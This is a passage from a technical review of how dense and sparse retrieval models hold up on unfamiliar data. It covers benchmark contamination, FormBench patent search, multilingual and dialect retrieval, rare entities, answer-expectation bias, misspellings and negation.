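| GTE (large v1.5) | 0.361 | 0.587 | 13 of 14 | 0.794 |
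| NV-Embed-v2 (2025) | 0.389 | 0.612 | 13 of 14 | 0.876 |

DPR, the retriever of Karpukhin and colleagues, beat BM25 on only one dataset, Natural Questions, which had supplied some of its training examples. TAS-B had a large lead over BM25 on MS MARCO, the source of its training examples, but no lead on the BEIR average. Anyone judging TAS-B by its MS MARCO score would have expected far too much of it elsewhere.

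### Where newer models stand

Dense retrievers now usually beat BM25 on unfamiliar subjects, at least for English text like BEIR's. Velev classes 25 models as dense, including ColBERTv2, which is a multi-vector model. Of these, 19 beat BM25 on the BEIR average, one tied and five older ones scored lower. On LoTTE, NV-Embed-v2 put a relevant document in the top five for 88% of questions, compared with 48% for BM25.

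BM25 still came first of all 33 systems on one dataset, Touché-2020, where the task is to find arguments on controversial questions. It scored 0.442, and the best dense model scored 0.369. In *Systematic Evaluation of Neural Retrieval Models on the Touché 2020 Argument Retrieval Subset of BEIR* (2024), Thakur, Bonifacio and colleagues found that learned systems tended to return very short passages, many of which contained no argument. They also found that annotators had never judged many of the passages these systems returned. After they removed the short passages and judged the missing ones, the learned systems scored much higher, but BM25 stayed ahead. Flaws in the test therefore explain only part of the original gap, and the rest reflects a real weakness in the learned systems that an average over 14 datasets would have hidden.

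Newer models also tend to fail on the same queries. Velev took the hardest tenth of the MS MARCO queries for each system and measured how much these lists overlapped. Two newer general-purpose dense models share about two-thirds of their hardest queries, so someone who gets nothing useful from one will often get nothing useful from another.

Many newer models expect an instruction along with the query, and their developers often write a different one for each test dataset. Velev used one instruction per model, and NV-Embed-v2 scored 0.027 below its published BEIR average, while KaLM-Embedding scored 0.09 below. Velev suspects the wording of the instructions caused these gaps. A library or law firm with a new kind of collection has no tuned instruction to copy, so its results would probably be closer to the lower figures.

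Results are much weaker on harder queries. Killingback and Zamani (2025), in *Benchmarking Information Retrieval Models on Complex Retrieval Tasks*, argue that datasets drawn from search engines mostly contain queries that people expected the engine to handle. Each query in their collection, CRUMB, has several requirements. Its eight tasks include matching a patient's history to clinical trials and finding a half-remembered film. The best model, GTE Qwen 7B, averaged an nDCG@10 of 0.346 and a recall@100 of 0.587. BM25, which matches keywords, did worse, averaging 0.128 and 0.235.

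Some failures would be serious for anyone who needed complete results. The average patient in the clinical-trial task has about 151 relevant trials. The highest recall@1000 of any model was 0.625, so a doctor who read a thousand results would still miss more than a third of the relevant trials.

The composition of the training data made a large difference. Lion DS 8B and Promptriever are dense retrievers built on versions of the same language model and trained on MS MARCO. For Promptriever, the developers added instructions to the training queries, along with hard negatives that failed only one of the stated requirements. Promptriever averaged 0.318 on CRUMB, compared with 0.179 for Lion DS 8B. Killingback and Zamani caution that the two models also differ in training loss and other respects. Still, a model trained on a narrow source can evidently do well on distant tasks, so the subject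 matter of the training examples isn't the only factor in performance.

On the SetOps task, BM25 beat five of the eight learned models. The queries ask for combinations such as "German spy comedy films, or 2000s comedy-drama mystery films", and come from QUEST, the same source as the George Sand example. Sparse versions of the Lion models, which give every word in the vocabulary its own learned weight, scored 0.217 and 0.231, while both dense versions scored 0.156. This could be because single vectors struggle with arbitrary combinations, or because the task mostly requires matching names and dates. The test can't separate these two explanations.

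Neither comparison covers generative retrieval, in which a model writes out the identifier of a document instead of comparing vectors. The model has to learn which identifier belongs to which document, so documents added after training are an obvious problem. In *On the Robustness of Generative Information Retrieval Models* (2025), Liu, Zhang and colleagues compared generative models with dense retrievers on reworded queries, new types of query, new tasks and enlarged collections. They concluded that generative retrieval needs to become more robust to unfamiliar conditions.

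### Training on the test's own sources

BEIR could measure transfer in 2021 because few systems had trained on its datasets. Several of those datasets include training examples, which developers now use. *NV-Embed* (Lee, Roy and colleagues, 2025) lists training data from seven of the 14 BEIR datasets in the table's comparison, including Natural Questions, the financial questions and the fact-checking claims. For those seven, the test measures how well the model handles new queries from a source it trained on.

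Comparing NV-Embed-v2 with RepLLaMA gives a rough idea of how much this matters, because RepLLaMA is about the same size but learned from MS MARCO alone. In the scores Velev reports, NV-Embed-v2 leads by 0.11 on the seven datasets it trained on and by 0.05 on the other seven. Even the smaller figure may be too high, because one of the other seven datasets consists of Stack Exchange questions, and NV-Embed's training data also include Stack Exchange.

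RepLLaMA, which was not trained on BEIR data, still beats BM25 by 0.107 on average and on 13 of the 14 datasets. Its underlying language model was presumably trained on much of Wikipedia, but that is true of nearly every current model. Transfer has therefore improved since 2021, although by less than the top leaderboard scores suggest.

The maintainers of MTEB, a public leaderboard for models that turn text into vectors, have tried to make the problem visible. Chung, Kerboua and colleagues (2025), in *Maintaining MTEB*, define a zero-shot score

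$$z=1-\frac{n_{\text{train}}}{n_{\text{total}}}$$

where $n_{\text{total}}$ is the number of datasets in the benchmark and $n_{\text{train}}$ is the number that the model trained on. One model, e5-mistral-7b-instruct, has a score of 95% on the English benchmark and still performs well across it. On an older version of the benchmark, the highest-ranking models got their results by training on its tasks.

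The score depends only on how many of a benchmark's datasets a model was trained on. If a benchmark has 20 datasets, a model trained on examples from one of them scores 95%, whether it used 100 examples or a million. A developer could also train a model on imitation queries that a language model wrote for the benchmark's own documents, and on a strict reading of the formula the model would still score 100%.

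The score also relies on developers to disclose what they trained on. At first, the leaderboard showed only models that scored 100% or had unknown training data. Users objected because this hid strong models whose developers had been honest about their training data, while models whose developers had disclosed nothing stayed on the list. Chung and colleagues removed the filter and now show the score beside the results.

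A second response is to keep some of the test secret. *Introducing RTEB* (2025), a post on Hugging Face, announced a retrieval benchmark that combines open datasets with private ones that only the MTEB maintainers can run. If a model does much worse on the private datasets than rivals with similar open scores, its developers have probably fitted it to the open ones.

Private data make memorising the answers much harder, but they also stop outsiders from finding mislabelled or unjudged documents, such as those later found in Touché-2020. The data don't stay perfectly private either, because the maintainers have to send the texts to a commercial service to test it. A private test can also be unrepresentative of what people search for. The post acknowledges that about half of RTEB's retrieval datasets began as question-answering datasets, in which the question and the passage may share many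 words. Killingback and Zamani make the same complaint about BEIR.

### FormBench: recipes in patents

Another way to avoid familiar test data is to build a test in a field that general training sets barely cover. *FORMBENCH* (Venugopal, Olivetti and Welch, 2026) uses U.S. patents on formulations, the recipes for products such as paints, adhesives, medicines and cosmetics. A typical query is for the range of carboxylate chain lengths that protects magnesium alloys in car coolant. The same chemical may thicken one product and clean another, so recognising the subject is not enough to find the right text.

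The test has 5,459 queries, each with one correct passage, and two collections of about a million passages. In the first collection, C0, the wrong passages were picked at random from other patents. In the second, C1, the wrong passages come from the same broad branch of chemistry as the correct ones and include the rest of each correct passage's patent.

The table shows nDCG@10 except where marked. "Fine-tuned" means further trained on 44,413 FormBench queries, none from the same patents as the test queries. The last column comes from a sample of 1,500 queries that a language model rewrote to share fewer words with the correct passage.

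| | C0 | C1 | C1, recall@100 | C1, rewritten queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.467 | 0.375 | 0.837 | 0.085 |
| Qwen3-Embed | 0.265 | 0.232 | 0.572 | 0.123 |
| Qwen3-Embed, fine-tuned | 0.484 | 0.409 | 0.818 | 0.216 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 0.213 | 0.009 | 0.045 | 0.006 |
| Voyage-4-large | 0.183 | 0.006 | 0.034 | not tested |

BM25 did much better than Qwen3-Embed, the best of the three general open models before fine-tuning. ChEmbed, a model specialised in chemistry, scored 0.246, slightly better than Qwen3-Embed. At first sight, these results resemble those of BEIR in 2021.

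#### Do the queries favour keyword matching?

Much of BM25's lead depends on how the queries were written. The language model Claude Sonnet 4 wrote each query from the passage that answers it. It was instructed to avoid direct quotation, but technical terms are hard to avoid. In the sample of queries that was later rewritten, 69% of the original vocabulary, weighted towards rare words, also appeared in the correct passage. Venugopal and colleagues sorted the queries by this overlap and found that BM25 scored 0.192 on the quarter with the least overlap and 0.508 on the quarter with the most.

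They then had GPT-4o rewrite the sample in up to three rounds. A single rewrite lowered BM25's score from 0.377 to 0.294, still above the untuned Qwen3-Embed at 0.220. After the heaviest rewriting, the overlap fell to 26% and Qwen3-Embed scored higher than BM25, as the table shows. Every learned model also lost between 33% and 52% of its score. These losses may have occurred because some rewritten queries no longer meant the same thing, but nobody has checked this.

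It is unknown which of these versions resembles real searches. A formulation chemist who knows the vocabulary might type something close to the original queries, while a chemist from a neighbouring field might not. Four practising formulation scientists ranked the intended passage first in 93% of 72 judgements, so the queries do have sensible answers. But those scientists didn't write any queries, and the paper names queries written by chemists as the most important next step.

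#### The near-zero scores

All four commercial services tested, two from OpenAI and two from Voyage AI, scored below 0.01 on C1. Venugopal and colleagues attribute this to what they call geometric collapse, in which the services give all formulation passages such similar vectors that their ranking is close to arbitrary. As evidence, they report that the average similarity score drops by only 0.096 between the first and the hundredth result for OpenAI's larger model, compared with 0.177 to 0.206 for the fine-tuned models.

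That evidence is weak because a ranking depends only on the order of the scores, and a model whose scores all fall in a narrow band can still order them perfectly. The explanation would also be surprising, because it requires services from two companies to share an extreme weakness that three unrelated open models lack entirely. OpenAI's larger model keeps 4% of its C0 score on C1, while the untuned open models keep 85% to 89%. Yet on a separate test of chemistry papers, the same OpenAI model scored 0.780, close to Qwen3-Embed's 0.820.

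A fault in the C1 index could produce similar results. In three of the paper's five worked examples, OpenAI's top result is numbered very close to the correct passage. One is the preceding passage of the same patent, one is from the patent with the next number, and one is from a patent nine numbers away. Errors like these would be common if the software had attached vectors to the labels of neighbouring passages. They could also occur without a fault, since passages from one patent are naturally alike and the patents with consecutive numbers share a classification code.

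On the chemistry papers, the researchers' scoring program came within 0.001 of the published results for three of four models. For OpenAI's larger model, it gave 0.780, while the published result was 0.775. This comparison doesn't test the C1 index, however. The data and code are private until the paper passes peer review, so outsiders can't settle the matter yet. The results for the open models and BM25 don't depend on it.

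#### What fine-tuning changed

Fine-tuning raised Qwen3-Embed's score on C1 from 0.232 to 0.409, and two smaller models improved by similar amounts. Only Qwen3-Embed ended up scoring higher than BM25. BM25 still had the correct passage in its top 100 slightly more often (83.7% of queries against 81.8%), which matters more to someone who intends to read all 100.

The gain of 0.177 does not isolate the effect of unfamiliar chemistry. The same language model wrote the training and test queries from the same instructions, so the retriever could also have learned that model's phrasing. On the separate test of chemistry papers, fine-tuning on FormBench raised Qwen3-Embed's score by only 0.009, so what the retriever learned seems largely specific to FormBench or to patents.

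Training on more patent text alone didn't help. Venugopal and colleagues trained one model, Nomic, to fill in missing words in 800 million tokens (words or word fragments) of the patent text, without example queries. Its score fell from 0.147 to 0.008. Contrastive training on example queries then raised the score to 0.367, the same as without the extra text, so at least in this case, the model had lacked queries paired with answers.

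Larger collections also lowered scores, as they did on LIMIT. With about 23,000 random wrong passages, OpenAI's larger model scored 0.497 and the untuned Qwen3-Embed scored 0.518. With about 749,000, their scores fell by roughly half, to 0.235 and 0.285.

### Languages and dialects

Everything so far concerns English. For other languages, the standard test is MIRACL (Zhang, Thakur and colleagues, 2023). It covers 18 languages and uses each language's Wikipedia as the collection. Native speakers made about 726,000 relevance judgements for 78,000 queries. That is only about nine passages per query, so some relevant passages must have gone unjudged.

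One of the original baselines, mDPR, is close to a pure test of transfer between languages. Its developers started from a language model trained on Wikipedia text in about a hundred languages, then trained it for search using only English example queries from MS MARCO. The scores are nDCG@10.

| | Passages in the collection | BM25 | mDPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 32.9 million | 0.351 | 0.394 |
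| Chinese | 4.9 million | 0.180 | 0.512 |
| Telugu | 0.52 million | 0.494 | 0.356 |
| Swahili | 0.13 million | 0.383 | 0.299 |

The Chinese result shows that a system can work in a language without any example queries in that language, presumably because the underlying language model was trained on plenty of Chinese text. Keyword matching did better in Telugu and Swahili, where the model had much less training text. But BM25 also beat mDPR in Finnish, which has a large Wikipedia, and BM25's own scores vary with how well the software splits each language into words. Newer multilingual models score far higher on MIRACL than mDPR, but several developers train on MIRACL's training set, so its scores, like BEIR's, are now weaker evidence of transfer.

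Adding languages to a model may make it worse at the languages it already handles. Velev notes that the English-only versions of two model families, GTE and BGE, do better on English tests than their newer multilingual versions. In a third family, E5, the multilingual version does better. The trade-off between groups in the Welsh example therefore seems to occur in practice, though not in every case.

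Dialects are harder for both keyword and learned search. *Cross-Dialect Information Retrieval* (Litschko, Kraus and colleagues, 2025) tests search on Wikipedia articles in seven German dialects. Dialects have no standard spelling, so the same word can appear in many forms, and keyword methods did poorly. Multilingual models trained on other languages didn't transfer well either. Translating the documents reduced the gap. Dialect speakers therefore can't rely on BM25 as a fallback the way Telugu speakers can.

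In a collection with documents in several languages, a document's language can affect its rank. Sharma, Murray and Xiao found in *Faux Polyglot* (2024) that language-model-based search favoured documents in the query's language. Park and Lee found in *Investigating Language Preference of Multilingual RAG Systems* (2025) that retrievers favoured the query's language and languages with a lot of available text, such as English.

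Suppose a retriever in effect adds 0.08 to the score of any document in the query's language. For a question in Swahili, a complete answer in English might score 0.70, while a partial answer in Swahili might score 0.65 + 0.08 = 0.73 and rank first. That order may be right for a reader who knows no English, but it is an error if the system translates its answers anyway. If English documents get the bonus instead, the only local account of a local event can rank too low for readers to find.

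### Poor training or missing documents?

A Swahili speaker may get bad search results because the system is poorly trained or because there is nothing good in Swahili to find. Test scores are misleading here because poor training lowers them, but a small collection raises them by leaving fewer wrong passages that could rank above the right one. MIRACL's English collection is about 250 times the size of its Swahili one. On a Swahili collection as large as the English one, mDPR would very likely have scored well below 0.299, so the table understates how much worse it performs in Swahili than in English.

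A small collection is worse for users because it answers fewer questions. MIRACL's scores don't reflect this, because all its queries have at least one relevant passage. The annotators also found questions for which every passage they judged was irrelevant, and Thakur and colleagues later published these separately as NoMIRACL. To know how well Swahili speakers are served, we need both the share of questions the collection can answer and the share of those questions for which the system finds the answer. If the collection can answer 40% of questions and the system finds 80% of those answers, users get an answer 32% of the time. A perfect retriever would raise that only to 40%.

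Belebele, a reading-comprehension dataset by Bandarkar and colleagues (2023), has the same 488 passages and 900 questions in 122 languages and language varieties, including several kinds of spoken Arabic. When researchers use it to test retrieval, a lower score in one language can't come from a smaller collection, though it may come from a poor translation rather than the model. Searching only 488 passages is also very easy. Scores in FormBench fell steeply as the collection grew, so two languages with equal scores on such a small test could have very different scores in a collection of a million documents.

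## Tests that change one property of the query

Belebele changes the language of a test while keeping the passages and questions the same. Researchers can also change only how well known a name is, how a query is spelled or whether it contains "not". If the score drops when only the spelling changes, the spelling caused the drop. When a system is moved from web questions to chemistry patents, however, the vocabulary, the length of the passages, the size of the collection and the quality of the labels all change, and any of them could lower its score.

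The average effect of a change on $n$ queries is

$$\Delta=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(s(q_i')-s(q_i)\big)$$

where $s$ is the score, $q_i$ the original query and $q_i'$ the altered one. Because each query is compared with itself, differences in difficulty between queries largely cancel. If the scores before and after the change have the same spread and a correlation of $\rho$, two separate sets of queries would each have to be $1/(1-\rho)$ times as large to give an equally precise answer. With a correlation of 0.8, 200 altered queries are as informative as two unrelated sets of 1,000.

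These tests can mislead if a rewrite meant to change only the wording also changes the meaning, as may have happened with some of the FormBench rewrites. A drop in performance also shows only that the property affects the model, not why. To attribute the drop to a lack of training examples, researchers have to measure or change the training data, and most of the studies below did neither.

### Rare names

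*Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers* (Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues, 2021) introduced EntityQuestions, the classic test of rare names. Its questions come from facts in Wikidata, a public database that links people, places and things by relations such as "place of birth". Each relation has a fixed question pattern, so "Where was Arve Furset born?" differs from the same question about a film star only in the name. Dense retrievers did far worse than BM25 on these simple questions.

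The researchers tested dense retrievers on common and rare names, using question patterns that were in the training data and patterns that weren't. On unseen patterns, the retrievers worked only for common names. Once training included the pattern, they also worked for rare names, as the earlier example of the 8th Dalai Lama's birthplace suggested. But adding more training questions didn't solve the general problem.

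The comparison of patterns is better controlled than the comparison of names because it changes the training data. Replacing a famous name with an obscure one also changes the passage that the retriever must find, and passages about obscure people may be shorter or vaguer. The BM25 results help to rule out this explanation, since passages that were hard to find in general would presumably have been hard for BM25 to find too.

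### The Argus study

Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) studied which entities (people, places, works and so on) a retriever tends to miss regardless of the query in *With Argus Eyes*. They randomly sampled seven million Wikidata entities, kept those with an English Wikipedia page, and used the first paragraph of that page as the entity's document.

For each target entity $x$, they collected the set $\mathcal{T}_x$ of entities that Wikidata links to it directly. A church called St. Martin's might link to Romanesque architecture, for example. They then used each linked entity $t$ as a query and had the retriever rank 800 candidates, namely the target and 799 "neutral" entities with no direct link to $t$. The Retrieval Probability Score (RPS) is the share of these queries for which the target reaches the top $k$:

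$$\text{RPS}_k(x)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}_x|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal{T}_x}\mathbb{1}\left[\text{rank}(x\mid t)\le k\right]$$

The term in the sum is 1 if the target ranks $k$th or higher and 0 otherwise. With $k=50$, a church that has five links and reaches the top 50 for one of them scores 0.2. A random ranking would score 50/800, or 0.0625, on average.

Contriever, a widely used dense retriever, had an average RPS of about 0.11, less than twice the chance level. But Taghavi and colleagues also report, in the same paper, that a dummy predictor that guesses an RPS of 0 for every entity has a mean absolute error of 0.23 for Contriever. That error must equal the average RPS, so the two figures should match, since both use 800 candidates and a cut-off of 50. On either figure, Contriever missed the target more than three-quarters of the time.

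#### Predicting the misses

Taghavi and colleagues also trained small models, called probes, to predict an entity's RPS from its vector alone, without running any searches. Predicted and measured scores had a correlation of 0.64 to 0.78, depending on the retriever. An operator could in principle use such a probe to find entities the retriever is likely to miss before anyone types a query.

The probes also sorted entities into three bands (RPS below 0.33, from 0.33 to 0.66, and above 0.66). The table compares the probes' accuracy with the accuracy of always guessing the most common band, which can be calculated from the paper's dummy predictors.

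| | Average RPS implied by the dummy predictor | Correlation of probe with RPS | Accuracy of probe | Accuracy of always guessing the commonest band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 0.23 | 0.66 | 79.5% | 75.3% |
| BGE-M3 | 0.25 | 0.68 | 78.1% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3-Embedding | 0.28 | 0.78 | 76.4% | 67.7% |
| Jina-v3 | 0.34 | 0.67 | 65.5% | 54.8% |
| ReasonIR-8B | 0.50 | 0.78 | 67.4% | 42.9% |

Contriever's probe looks accurate mainly because three-quarters of all entities fall in the lowest band. The ReasonIR probe is more impressive because its correlation of 0.78 means that the vector accounts for about 60% of the variation in RPS, so the misses are not random.

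The vector also encodes what kind of thing the entity is, though, and the probes may rely heavily on this. A footballer's Wikidata links lead to a country, a birthplace and an occupation, and the opening paragraph about France has little in common with any particular footballer. An album's links may lead to a band whose paragraph mentions the album by name. A probe that could only distinguish footballers from albums might therefore predict RPS fairly well, even if famous and obscure footballers did equally badly.

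#### Does RPS measure failed searches?

A Wikidata link is a weak stand-in for relevance. Thousands of buildings may link to Romanesque architecture, and someone who searches for the style doesn't need all of them. Wikidata is also incomplete, so the neutral candidates could include another Romanesque church whose style nobody has recorded. Ranking that church highly would lower the retriever's score.

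The queries are also artificial, since nobody types the opening paragraph of a Wikipedia article into a search box. For retrievers that give a vector for each word fragment, Taghavi and colleagues averaged only the vectors for the entity's name instead of using the retriever's usual vector for the whole text. In many retrievers built on large language models, a word's vector can reflect only that word and the words before it. Wikipedia articles usually open with the name, so in such a retriever the name's vector would contain almost no information from the rest of the paragraph.

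Taghavi and colleagues checked RPS against ordinary search tests by comparing the relevant documents a retriever found with those it missed. They scored each document by the highest predicted RPS of any name in it. With Contriever, the documents it found scored higher in all six tasks. With BGE-M3, the pattern reversed on PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks, where the documents it found scored 8 to 10 points lower out of 100. RPS therefore seems to be related to real search results with some retrievers, but a low score doesn't prove that users will miss a document.

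### The Argus repair

The repair adds explanations to documents before indexing them. Software picks out the names in each document, and the probe predicts an RPS for each name. If the prediction is below 0.3, BM25 retrieves two paragraphs for the name from a collection of Wikipedia opening paragraphs. In one version, called document expansion, the system appends each paragraph to a separate copy of the document and indexes the copies beside the original. In the other version, a language model writes a single copy with short explanations after the names, such as "Swiss Catholic church in Zurich".

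Taghavi and colleagues tried both versions with eight retrievers on three difficult test collections: BRIGHT, ImpliRet (where the documents only imply the relevant facts) and RAR-b (reasoning problems recast as search). Document expansion raised nDCG@10 by an average of 4.5 points out of 100, or 0.045 on the scale used so far. The average gain was 7.4 points on ImpliRet, 4.3 on BRIGHT and 1.8 on RAR-b.

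The probe's contribution is less clear. With BGE-M3, it flagged 95% of the names in BRIGHT, so it ruled out very few. On three BRIGHT subjects, the repair raised BGE-M3's score from 10.4 to 13.9. Adding paragraphs for every name, flagged or not, raised it to 13.3 in one of the paper's tables and 12.6 in another. Most of the gain therefore came from explaining names, not from choosing which ones to explain. Adding irrelevant paragraphs raised the score only to 10.9, so extra text alone accounted for little of the gain.

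The tables also give different RAR-b scores for BGE-M3 with the repair. One lists 20.3 and another lists 25.5, which is exactly ReasonIR's score. The paper's main results support the lower figure. If it is right, and the second table's other entries are correct, explaining randomly chosen names (21.2) worked better than explaining those the probe had flagged (20.3).

Document expansion also makes the index much larger. With two copies per flagged name, BGE-M3's index gains about 1.9 copies per document on BRIGHT and 4.8 on ImpliRet. When Taghavi and colleagues kept the index at its original size by replacing each document with its explained version, BGE-M3 kept most of the gain from this kind of explanation. A harder problem is that the repair needs an encyclopedia entry for every name. A village councillor or a new laboratory compound is likely to have none, although help matters most for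 such names.

### Retrievers that favour the answer they expect

A retriever can also make mistakes when its language model has learned an answer to the question from general text, because this can bias the search towards passages that mention that answer. Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026) tested for this in *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, using pairs of invented one-sentence passages.

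One query asks for the country of citizenship of an Indian politician. In the simpler test, the two passages are identical except that one gives his citizenship as India and the other as Bulgaria. A retriever that used only the person and the relation would choose each about half the time. In the harder test, one passage gives India as the place where he died, and the other gives Bulgaria as his country of citizenship. Only the second passage is about citizenship, so a retriever that followed the query strictly would always choose it.

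To measure how strongly a model expected an answer, they had it complete a sentence such as "… is a citizen of" and compared the probabilities of the two countries:

$$x=\log p(\text{India})-\log p(\text{Bulgaria})$$

For each retriever, they sampled 1,000 questions for which $x$ was positive. The table shows how often each retriever preferred the passage with the expected answer.

| | Same relation (50% if unbiased) | Wrong relation (0% if strict) |
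|---|---|---|
| DPR | 62.5% | 36.6% |
| Contriever | 72.3% | 38.2% |
| E5-large | 91.5% | 56.5% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 90.9% | 46.1% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 94.6% | 65.0% |

The preference grew with the strength of the expectation. On the half of the questions with the largest $x$, Qwen3-8B chose the wrong relation 75% of the time, compared with 55% on the other half. The correlation between $x$ and the difference in retrieval scores was positive for all eight retrievers in both tests.

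The figures for the wrong relation probably exaggerate the problem, because some of the "wrong" relations come close to answering the question. For questions about someone's native language, one substitute was a language the person wrote in, which is reasonable evidence. Qwen3-8B preferred that substitute in 88% of cases, but it never preferred the substitute for questions about diplomatic relations, which was a shared border. The competing passage was also usually false, and a searcher might well prefer a true sentence on a related point. The rates don't apply to all questions, because the sample left out those where the model didn't predict the standard answer.

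The bias does more harm when a question has several right answers. Avigad and colleagues tested this on QAMPARI, a set of such questions with ordinary passages, by comparing answers that the model ranked as likely with right answers that it ranked as unlikely. For every retriever, passages supporting the likely answers tended to rank higher. Someone searching for all the treatments for an illness could therefore find the best-known one near the top and the others further down, even if the best-known one had recently gone out of date.

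Avigad and colleagues also calculated $x$ with each language model as it was before search training. The correlations were much the same (0.22 instead of 0.21 for DPR in the simpler test, and 0.46 instead of 0.47 for Qwen3-8B). The expectation therefore seems to come mostly from the models' general training text, so better search examples might not remove it.

### Short queries with common words

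*Dense Retrievers Can Fail on Simple Queries* (2025) introduces CapRetrieval, a test where rare names and long questions can't explain failures because the queries contain neither. It has 404 queries in Chinese, such as "watermelon", "wedding" and "a sleeping baby", and 3,024 captions of photos and screenshots. Two researchers labelled every caption for every query, so false negatives, a problem in most test collections, should be rare. The table shows nDCG@10 on the Chinese original and an English translation.

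| | Parameters | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | | 0.665 | 0.696 |
| BGE | 0.1 billion | 0.789 | 0.673 |
| GTE | 0.1 billion | 0.797 | 0.758 |
| GTE | 1.5 billion | 0.774 | 0.720 |
| GTE | 7 billion | 0.866 | 0.834 |
| E5 | 7 billion | 0.764 | 0.771 |
| Qwen3 | 8 billion | 0.846 | 0.784 |

People scored 0.978 on a tenth of the Chinese queries. Larger models did not always do better. The GTE model with 1.5 billion parameters did worse than the one with 0.1 billion. For "watermelon", the larger of two BGE models ranked a basket of fruit with lettuce, kiwis and tomatoes above a tricycle loaded with watermelons. For "purple flower", it ranked purple butterflies above a field of lavender. BM25 would have found the watermelons. On queries for a single thing, it beat the small BGE model 40% of the time and lost 28% of the time. On queries with complex conditions, it won 7% of the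 time and lost 73%.

The researchers suspected that ordinary training queries cover the gist of a passage and ignore its details. To test this, they had a language model write new training queries for the small BGE model. They kept the training passages the same and used either summaries and long questions, or keywords and short phrases, as the queries.

| Training of the small BGE model | CapRetrieval | Product search | Video search |
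|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.789 | 0.646 | 0.699 |
| Summaries of captions | 0.846 | 0.625 | 0.675 |
| Keywords from captions | 0.886 | 0.583 | 0.616 |
| Both | 0.918 | 0.602 | 0.652 |

With both types of query, a model with 0.1 billion parameters beat every larger one. This is strong evidence that the original model lacked suitable examples and that its vectors could hold the details. Some of the gain came from familiarity with captions, since summaries alone produced 0.057 of the total 0.129. Keywords from web articles, without any captions, still raised the score to 0.872.

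But training on details made product and video search worse. Given a query for the Chinese edition of the second season of *Alone*, the model trained on keywords could put too much weight on "season 2" or "Chinese" and too little on the title. The researchers call this trade-off between kinds of query the granularity dilemma, and they haven't found a way to avoid it. It is much like the trade-off between English and Welsh.

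Common words also don't help when the relevant text is about something else. *LUCid* (Okite, Misra and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an assistant can find useful facts in a user's earlier conversations. For "Recommend a good workout routine for me", the relevant conversation might reveal the user's age without mentioning exercise. On the hardest 895 queries, a system using Contriever had a relevant conversation in its top five only 0.7% of the time. If just one of the 200 conversations were relevant, picking five at random would find it 2.5% of the time. The score can fall below chance because the researchers chose relevant conversations that were dissimilar to the query and irrelevant ones that were similar to it. The test shows that similarity isn't the same as usefulness, but it doesn't measure how often this matters in ordinary use.

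### Misspellings and rewording

A typing error in a rare word removes that word's whole contribution to the BM25 score. The language models in dense retrievers break unfamiliar words into fragments, and one wrong letter can produce fragments with quite different meanings.

Penha and colleagues (2022) devised five automatic changes meant to preserve a query's meaning: misspelling it, reordering its words, swapping in synonyms, paraphrasing it, and converting it to or from natural language. These changes lowered the scores of the systems of that time by about 20% on average. In *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) applied the same changes to recent dense retrievers built on large language models. Misspellings hurt these retrievers less than older ones built on smaller models like BERT, but synonyms still hurt nearly all of them. The effect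 of paraphrasing varied between datasets and was worst where queries were short, presumably because a short query has few other words to make up for a poor substitute.

Within the Qwen3 family, larger models tended to be more robust. Of the vector properties Li and colleagues examined, the best predictor of a model's sensitivity to small changes in wording was how evenly its document vectors spread out in direction. But when they trained a model to spread its vectors more evenly, it didn't become consistently more robust, so uneven spread may be a symptom of fragility rather than its cause.

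The drop in accuracy can be large for complete question-answering systems. *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (2026) tests retrieval-augmented generation in which the language model decides when to search. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with Contriever as the retriever.

| | Original | Grammar errors | Spelling errors | Variants written by people |
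|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, 2WikiMultiHopQA | 37.6 | 35.6 | 23.0 | 17.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SQuAD | 27.6 | 24.4 | 17.6 | 14.5 |
| QwQ-32B, 2WikiMultiHopQA | 26.6 | 24.4 | 21.0 | 20.0 |

Spelling errors reduced the smaller language model's right answers by 39% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one article, and the larger model's by 21%. The retriever did not cause all of this drop, because the language model also had to read the misspelled question. The human variants reduced performance more than any of the errors shown, which suggests that tests based only on automatic typos are too easy.

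### Negation

"Hotels that allow dogs" and "hotels that don't allow dogs" share nearly all their words but call for opposite results. Weller, Lawrie and Van Durme (2024) built a test called NevIR from pairs of documents that differ only by a negation, with one query written for each document. A system gets a pair right only if it ranks the correct document first for both queries, which random guessing does a quarter of the time. A system that ignores the negation will tend to rank the same document first both times, so it can easily score below chance.

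Most of the systems tested did no better than chance. Dense retrievers were among the worst, multi-vector models did somewhat better, and rerankers, which read the query and document together, did best. Larger models and models fine-tuned on similar pairs did better, but all of them still did much worse than people.

Van den Elsen and colleagues (2025) reproduced these results and added newer systems. The best were large language models that read a whole list of candidates and reorder it, but they too fell short of human performance. Fine-tuning on NevIR didn't reliably improve results on ExcluIR, another test, whose queries ask to exclude something. The models had apparently learned the style of one test more than the general meaning of "not". The gap with human performance has narrowed mainly in the reranking stage, which processes only a short list of candidates.

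### Which failures follow training frequency?

Rare names are the most likely case, but rarity is hard to define. *Think Before You Link* (Pengpun, Khanuja and Neubig, 2026) compared 15 measures of it, including page views, article length and the number of facts in Wikidata. The task was to match names in captioned images to Wikipedia articles, which is related to search but not the same. On average, the rarest 5% of entities by one measure shared only 37% of their members with the rarest 5% by another. Accuracy was lower for rare entities by every measure, falling from 81% overall to 43% for those with the fewest page views and 44% for those with the fewest recorded facts. An operator who checks only names with few page views would therefore miss many of the names on which a system fails.

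None of these measures is a count of training examples. Taghavi and colleagues attribute the blind spots they found to biases from training, but they didn't count examples either. EntityQuestions comes closest to showing an effect of training data, and the missing examples there were of question patterns as much as of names. The bias towards expected answers probably does depend on how often facts appear, but in the general text used to train the language model, where well-known facts are repeated many times. Unlike most of the other weaknesses, this bias was worse in the larger of the two Qwen3 models.

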